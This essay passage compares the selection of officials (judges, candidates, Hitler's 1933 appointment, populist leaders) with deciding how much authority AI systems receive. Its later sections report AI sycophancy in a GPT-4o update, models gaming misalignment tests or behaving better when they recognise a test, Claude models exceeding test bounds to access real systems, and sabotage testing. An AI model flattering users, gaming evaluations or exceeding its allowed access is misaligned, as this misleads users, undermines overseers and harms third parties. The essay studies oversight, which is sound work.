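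Ash and MacLeod (2016), in *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality*, object that a comparison between states does not show whether the method of selection caused the difference. They used reforms made between 1947 and 1994. When a state changed its method, judges chosen under the old rules served alongside judges chosen under the new ones. Both groups had the same pay and the same rules for keeping their seats, so a difference in their work should mostly reflect how the state had chosen them. The study of treasurers could not separate selection from incentives in this way.

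Ash and MacLeod ranked the judges on each court by how often later decisions cited their opinions favourably.

| Reform | Effect on the new judges' citations |
|---|---|
| From elections with party labels to a commission of experts | Citations rose |
| From elections with party labels to elections without them | Citations rose, partly because the new judges ruled on more important cases |
| From elections without party labels to a commission of experts | No measurable change, though the estimate is imprecise |

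Experts did better than voters who could see party labels, but not measurably better than voters who could not. One reason may be that the commission, made up of senior lawyers and retired judges, only nominates candidates. The governor makes the final choice and may favour his own party. Voters may also be better at assessing candidates than their choices in party elections suggest. Ash and MacLeod cite Lim and Snyder (2015), who found that lawyers' ratings of judicial candidates influenced voters only when the ballot had no party labels. Publishing experts' ratings might therefore achieve much of what intermediaries are meant to achieve, provided voters see no party labels.

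Citations measure how useful other judges find an opinion, and a judge could write influential opinions while treating the people in front of him unfairly. Ash and MacLeod found, however, for a small number of judges, that citations matched bar association ratings. They also cite a study of Canadian asylum cases by Norris (2019), which found that higher courts overturned fewer decisions by judges appointed after a reform to reduce partisanship. That reform changed who the government appointed without involving voters. Party loyalty seems to lower the quality of judges whether voters or officials choose them.

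### Party officials and voters in Sierra Leone

Legislators do less technical work than judges or treasurers, and persuasion is a larger part of their job. In most countries party officials choose the candidates for parliament. *An Experiment in Candidate Selection* (Casey, Kamara and Meriggi 2021) tested what happens when these officials learn what voters want.

Both major parties in Sierra Leone took part in an experiment in choosing candidates before the 2018 parliamentary election. Each party picked 46 races it was willing to include, and the researchers chose half of them at random. In those races, the people seeking the nomination debated at a party convention, which local radio broadcast. The researchers then polled voters and gave party officials a one-page report of the results, which the officials could ignore. In the other races, officials chose candidates as usual, without consulting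 voters.

Officials nominated the voters' favourite 38 percent of the time when choosing as usual, and 61 percent of the time with the conventions and polls. A random choice would have done so roughly a quarter of the time, since a race had about four contenders on average.

Ninety percent of local officials told Casey and colleagues that voters shared their own first choice, so they did not think they were defying the voters. About half of these officials were wrong. In a third of the races, none of the officials interviewed could name the voters' favourite. Gerry had told the Philadelphia convention that designing men misled the people, but these officials were badly informed about what voters wanted.

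Officials and voters largely agreed about what makes a good candidate. Both preferred contenders who had helped to provide roads, classrooms, farm tools and other local benefits, and who were careful and honest with money. To test this second quality, the researchers gave each contender an envelope of travel money, told him it held 150,000 leones, and asked him to check the amount. It held 180,000, and 46 percent of the contenders returned some of the extra. Support for those who did was 5 percentage points higher among voters and 9 points higher among officials. Officials also seemed to give more weight than voters to education and experience in office, although the evidence for this difference is weak.

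These officials were therefore at least as good as voters at recognising several aspects of competence. Yet giving voters more say did not clearly make the candidates worse, and may have made them better. Candidates chosen by the new method had worked on an average of about two and a half projects, compared with the usual two. This difference was statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers corrected for having tested seven specific traits. The candidates' average score for cognitive ability was somewhat lower under the new method, which could also be due to chance.

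Eighteen months after the election, the researchers visited the winners in safe seats. Members chosen by the new method had spent 23 percent more on verified development projects. But there were only 48 seats and the pandemic cut the survey short, so this is very weak evidence about who governed better.

The experiment is also a poor test of demagoguery. Voters heard the contenders argue about policy, and the share who could name a contender without help rose from 47 to 58 percent. Party officials kept the final decision and could have blocked anyone they thought dangerous. The results support giving intermediaries better information about the public, not abolishing them.

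Research elsewhere is divided about party leaders. Casey and colleagues report that Hirano and Snyder found American primaries good at selecting competent candidates for safe seats with no incumbent. Dal Bó and others (2017) credit Swedish party leaders, who promote colleagues on merit, with helping bring able people into politics. Besley and others (2017) reply that a leader also has a reason to hold back able colleagues, who might replace him. A study of Sweden and Brazil by Folke, Persson and Rickne (2016) suggests that leaders follow the public even when they have the power to choose. Leaders were more likely to promote the politician with the most personal votes than an equally able runner-up.

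There is less evidence on indirect election. The comparison of American senators before and after 1913 found that they were no less politically experienced once voters, rather than state legislatures, elected them, although legislatures had supervised senators more closely.

### Hitler's appointment in 1933

The men who made Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany knew a lot about him. Under the German constitution of 1919, voters elected the president, who appointed the chancellor. In April 1932 they re-elected Paul von Hindenburg, an elderly field marshal, over Hitler by 53 percent to 37. In July the Nazis won 37 percent of the vote for parliament, more than any other party but not a majority.

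Hitler demanded full control of the government on 13 August, and Hindenburg refused. *Otto Meissner's Minutes of the Second Meeting between Hitler and Hindenburg* (1932) records that the president said he could not justify giving all power to one party, especially one so biased against people who disagreed with it. He refused again in November, in a message warning that a cabinet under Hitler that relied on the president's emergency powers would "perforce develop into a party dictatorship" (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *President Von Hindenburg Refuses to Give Adolph Hitler Chancellorship*).

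The Nazi vote had fallen to 33.1 percent in the November 1932 election, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Reich President Paul von Hindenburg Receives Newly Appointed Reich Chancellor* (1933). Yet Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, about two months after correctly predicting what would result from appointing him.

In a statement after the war, *Otto Meissner, State Secretary in the Office of the Reich President* (1945), Meissner, who ran the president's office, described what had changed. The chancellor, Kurt von Schleicher, had failed to split the Nazi party and asked for emergency powers to govern without parliament. Hindenburg doubted that this was constitutional. Meanwhile, Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, was negotiating with Hitler. Papen told Hindenburg that ministers from other right-wing parties would restrict Hitler's freedom of action,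 and that the Nazis might revolt if Hindenburg missed this chance. Several of the president's friends urged the same course.

Aristotle observed that a demagogue can court a small ruling group as well as a crowd. Hitler courted Hindenburg's son Oskar, who had opposed the Nazis until late January, when the two men spent about an hour alone at a private house. In the taxi home, Oskar said only that there was no help for it and that the Nazis had to join the government. Meissner thought Hitler had got him "under his spell".

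Conservatives also wanted the Nazis' votes in parliament, as History Today's *Adolf Hitler becomes German Chancellor* notes, and believed they could control a man with no experience of government. Only two other Nazis joined the first cabinet. German History in Documents and Images reports that Papen boasted that within two months they would have "pushed Hitler so far into the corner that he'll squeak". The mistake was common, and *Hitler Becomes Chancellor* (1933), from the same archive, quotes *The New York Times* calling the cabinet an "ingenious device" for keeping watch on him.

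Papen had counted ministers but gave too little thought to what they controlled. One of the two Nazis, Wilhelm Frick, became national interior minister. The other, Hermann Göring, took charge of the interior ministry of Prussia, the largest state, which gave him control of the Prussian police. By July the Nazis were the only legal party.

Hindenburg already recognized the main danger of making Hitler chancellor, so better information would hardly have prevented the appointment. The men involved in the choice lacked the other qualities that intermediaries need. Papen wanted to return to power, and became vice-chancellor. Hindenburg's advisers were a few friends and relatives who talked to one another, so he got little independent judgment from them. He was also 85 and had no next election to worry about. Hindenburg thought Hitler dangerous, but confidence in the other ministers made him seem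 safe enough to appoint. In this way, checks on a leader can weaken the selection process that is supposed to keep him out.

Some of this account relies on Meissner, who belonged to the president's inner circle and had good reason in 1945 to blame Papen. The intermediaries also had few good alternatives, because the Nazis and Communists together held a majority in parliament and neither would support a democratic government. The third of voters who backed the Nazis had helped to create that deadlock. But most voters had chosen other parties, and Hitler had lost the only national election in which he himself stood, the one for president, before a handful of insiders made him chancellor.

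### What populist leaders cost

Hitler is an extreme case, and most leaders who attack an elite on the people's behalf do not become dictators. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023), in *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, estimated how such leaders usually affect a country's income. They searched 770 books, chapters and articles for descriptions of 1,482 leaders of 60 countries between 1900 and 2020. They classified 51 of these leaders as populist, meaning that the leader made a struggle between "the people" and "the elites" the centre of his politics and claimed that he alone represented the people.

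The study compared each populist government in its main sample with a weighted average of countries that had no populist leaders. The weights were chosen so that the average had followed nearly the same economic path as the populist's country for the previous fifteen years. Fifteen years after the populist took office, income per person was about 10 percent lower than in the comparison countries. Debt and inflation tended to rise, and courts, the press and other checks on the government grew weaker.

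The gap appeared only after two or three years. A voter deciding whether to re-elect a populist after a four-year term would therefore have seen little of the damage. Populists also stayed in power for about eight years on average, twice as long as other leaders, and few left because they lost an election. These figures weaken the argument that voters can be left to correct their own mistakes.

The estimate may not isolate the effect of populism, because populists often come to power after a financial crisis, and a twin with the same past growth may not have suffered the same loss of trust. Chuang, Holian and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"*, repeated one of the simpler calculations, which had found that growth was 0.97 percentage points a year lower in the five years after a populist took office. When they added the years from 1915 to 1945, the loss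 shrank to 0.43 points and was no longer statistically significant. The result held up when they changed how they dated and selected the populist governments. They did not retest the comparison with twins, which produced the 10 percent figure and leaves out Hitler and Mussolini. The economic loss therefore seems fairly well established for the period since the Second World War, but uncertain before it.

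A populist in this sense need not be a demagogue in the pejorative sense. Funke and colleagues classified leaders by what they said, not by their honesty or skill, and their list includes both Junichiro Koizumi of Japan and Hitler. Populists' attacks on elites are also sometimes deserved. But rhetoric is useful for screening candidates because intermediaries can observe it before an election, whereas they can only guess at motives.

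They would still make many mistakes, because populist leaders are rare. Suppose 34 of every 1,000 candidates are populists, about the same proportion as among the leaders in the study. A filter that rejected 80 percent of populists and only 10 percent of everyone else would turn away 27 populists and 97 others. If the replacements were about as able as the people they replaced, those 97 errors would do the economy little harm, and avoiding 27 populists might justify them. The rejected candidates and their supporters would disagree, and a populist could use their anger in the next campaign.

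Many of the leaders on the list had passed through a kind of filter, because legislators decide who can govern in a parliamentary system. Viktor Orbán in Hungary, Narendra Modi in India and Benjamin Netanyahu in Israel all became prime minister with the support of a majority of legislators. But most of those legislators had campaigned as members of the leader's party or an allied one, so, like pledged electors, they had chosen before they took their seats.

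## Deciding how much authority to give AI systems

Somebody has to decide whether an AI system is fit for a task and how much it may do without a person's approval. A system that drafts a payment for an accountant to check has little authority. One that makes the payment has more, and one that sets the budget has more still. Aristotle and Madison wrote about human officials, so applying their ideas to software is only an analogy. It is useful because an AI system, like a demagogue, can appeal to the people judging it without being competent.

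### Who decides now

| Gatekeeper | What it decides | What it mostly sees |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Which system to use and which answers to accept | Whether the answers are clear, pleasant and apparently right |
| Developers | How to train a model, the program at the core of the system, and when to release it | Test results, user ratings and the opinions of their own staff |
| Outside evaluators | Whether to support or dispute a developer's claims | Their own tests and whatever the developer shares |
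| Regulators | Whether a company may sell a model, and on what conditions | Companies' reports and government tests |

Users can judge an AI system's competence when the results appear quickly, as when a programmer runs a piece of code it wrote. Someone who asks about a symptom may never learn whether the advice was good, and so has to judge it mostly by how convincing it sounded.

Developers have the most power, and their own rules are often the main limit on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy that gives its chief executive, board and others a chance to veto big advances in capability. But the company can change the policy at any time, so he concludes that it rests on trust.

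Outside evaluators, some of them in government, mostly advise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test that placed three Anthropic models, one of them unreleased, in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage the work. Regulators can do more than advise. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission restrict the sale of a model.

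### The flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, let its users' approval outweigh its experts' doubts in April 2025.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model involved, partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It later concluded that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

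Changing the weights alone can change which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval counts for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who were given access seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model.

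OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It admitted that launching the update had been "the wrong call".

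Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Aristotle thought tyrants attracted flatterers because they enjoyed flattery. OpenAI did not ask for a flatterer, but users' ratings probably helped to produce one. Users' approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. The trial with users was therefore a poor check on the training, since a model that has learned to please users will tend to please the ones who test it.

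The experts did only slightly better. They noticed that something was wrong but could not identify it, and a company that held back every update a tester found odd would release very little. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy. It also promised that behaviour problems could block a launch based on human judgment, even when users liked the new version. That would give its experts something like a veto, although they would still work for the company whose product they were judging.

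### Does persuasiveness cost accuracy?

One bad update cannot show how often a persuasive model is also less reliable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured this for political argument in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation. The researchers then used another model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, after checking on a sample that its ratings mostly matched those of professional fact-checkers.

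Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but most changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. The most effective instruction was to argue with facts and evidence. With it, 62 percent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Changes in how developers trained a model, or which version they offered, had mixed effects.

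| Change | Persuasion (percentage points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending, at each turn, the reply that a second model predicted would persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Replacing an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
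| Telling a model to use made-up evidence | −0.7, possibly chance | −2.5 |

Models persuaded mainly by packing their replies with claims, and those that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. The errors were probably a by-product, because the model told to make up evidence made more false claims but was no more convincing.

Persuasiveness and accuracy can also improve together. Among models given the same later training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Voters have to accept whatever relation exists between persuasiveness and competence among the candidates, but a developer can use training to change how the two are related in an AI model, for better or worse.

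The study is a limited guide to AI systems in general because its participants were paid volunteers, its models date from May 2025 or earlier, and accuracy in political argument is only one part of competence. Still, users who chose the more convincing of the two versions of GPT-4o would have picked the less accurate one.

### Would experts choose better?

Intermediaries need good information, a wish to use it, independence and somebody to answer to. Even experts can lack good information. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score proposals for new research. Four researchers scored each set separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Afterwards, researchers who felt strongly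 confident agreed with members of the other pair 68 percent of the time.

Baig and colleagues compared one pair of researchers with the other, so the improvement cannot come simply from a forceful researcher persuading his partner. Part of it comes from leaving out the less confident judgments. For the final test, they kept 92 comparisons in which the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Researchers agreed on an estimated 77 percent of these. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance.

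Researchers can agree and still be wrong, since they can share a mistake. Judging a proposal also differs from judging whether a system is safe to release, though both can involve forecasting dangers that nobody has seen yet. The results suggest that a small panel's verdict on such a question deserves limited trust unless the panel also shows its evidence. They also give little reason to let AI models judge instead.

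### An evaluator inside the company

An evaluator's independence depends heavily on the terms under which it works. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

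The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they say they changed none of their conclusions. That is encouraging, but reviewers may soften their criticism in advance when they know a company can veto it.

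The terms improved that month. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic gave up its veto and may demand redactions only in narrow categories, and that METR may say whether it thinks the redactions are justified. METR then studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. The public therefore had to take much of what METR learned on trust.

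Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks this would let outside scientists judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Publishing evidence is a promising way to make evaluators accountable to people outside the company they are judging, but redactions limit how well it can work.

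Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

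Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop it. The charge that METR lacks independence is less convincing, because METR, unlike a pledged elector, has evidently kept its own judgment. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk was low in July but thought the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

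### Candidates that please the examiner

A model that has learned to please examiners can mislead even a well-informed, independent evaluator. Companies publish their models' results on tests for misalignment, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game those tests. A good score is weaker evidence of competence when developers used similar scores to train the model. Anthropic acknowledges that models may also recognise a test and behave better in it than in ordinary use.

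### Where the comparison fails

Before deciding how much authority to give an AI model, an evaluator can test it many times under the same conditions, which nobody can do with a politician or a general. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while connected to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended test and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a single run would have looked clean about 79 percent of the time, and five runs in a row about 31 percent of the time. But repetition only helps catch faults that vary from run to run, so it would not expose a model that always recognised the test and behaved well because of it.

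A developer can also copy a model, so a single decision to release it can put the same official in millions of positions. Eleven copies would not provide eleven independent judgments, because they are all the same model. Madison counted on legislators with different interests to obstruct one another. Competing banks, newspapers and government departments may lose some of their differences without noticing if they all take advice from the same model.

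Voters must choose among existing candidates, whereas a developer builds the AI system and can train away a fault. But the developer also earns money from a system that people like, and it runs many of the tests used to evaluate that system.

### Limits, audits, short terms and removal

Nobody can be sure of choosing the right AI system, so the most useful constitutional defenses to borrow are probably those that work after a bad choice. The simplest is to limit the system's powers. AISI no longer gives models open internet access as standard practice in its cybersecurity tests. Similarly, a system that only needs to read a company's accounts should not be able to move money.

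Such limits have to exist in practice as well as on paper. Papen trusted Hitler's fellow ministers to restrain him without making sure they could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

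Audits of AI systems can be much more thorough than audits of Athenian officials were, because a developer can record nearly everything a model does. After these incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as serious. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January 2026 and was not discovered until August. The review also relied on a Claude model to find misconduct by Claude models, and that is a less independent auditor than Athenians would have wanted.

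Short terms would mean giving an AI system authority for a fixed period and reviewing the system before renewal. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) makes the related argument that regular assessments of a whole company look much more promising for judging misalignment than a single check when a model goes on sale. A developer may use a model internally before release, and a customer may give it new tools afterwards, so approval on the day of release can soon be out of date. If permission lapsed automatically, people who wanted to keep a system in place would have to justify renewing it, rather than critics having to prove that it had done harm.

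Removal worked fairly well for the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI began restoring the previous version four days after it started the release, while Athenians could exile a politician only once a year. OpenAI could do this because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the previous version. Once a developer has published a model's files, other people can keep using their copies even if the developer withdraws the model. A hospital will also find it hard to switch off an AI system if it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

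### Advice without office

These defenses work best on a system that performs a definite task, such as paying bills, because its owner can state what it may do and can take the task away. They are harder to apply to a system that gives advice. Aristotle's demagogue needed no office, and an AI system that advised legislators, judges and voters could likewise gain great power without anyone deciding to grant it. Requiring a human to sign every decision would not prevent this if the human nearly always signed.
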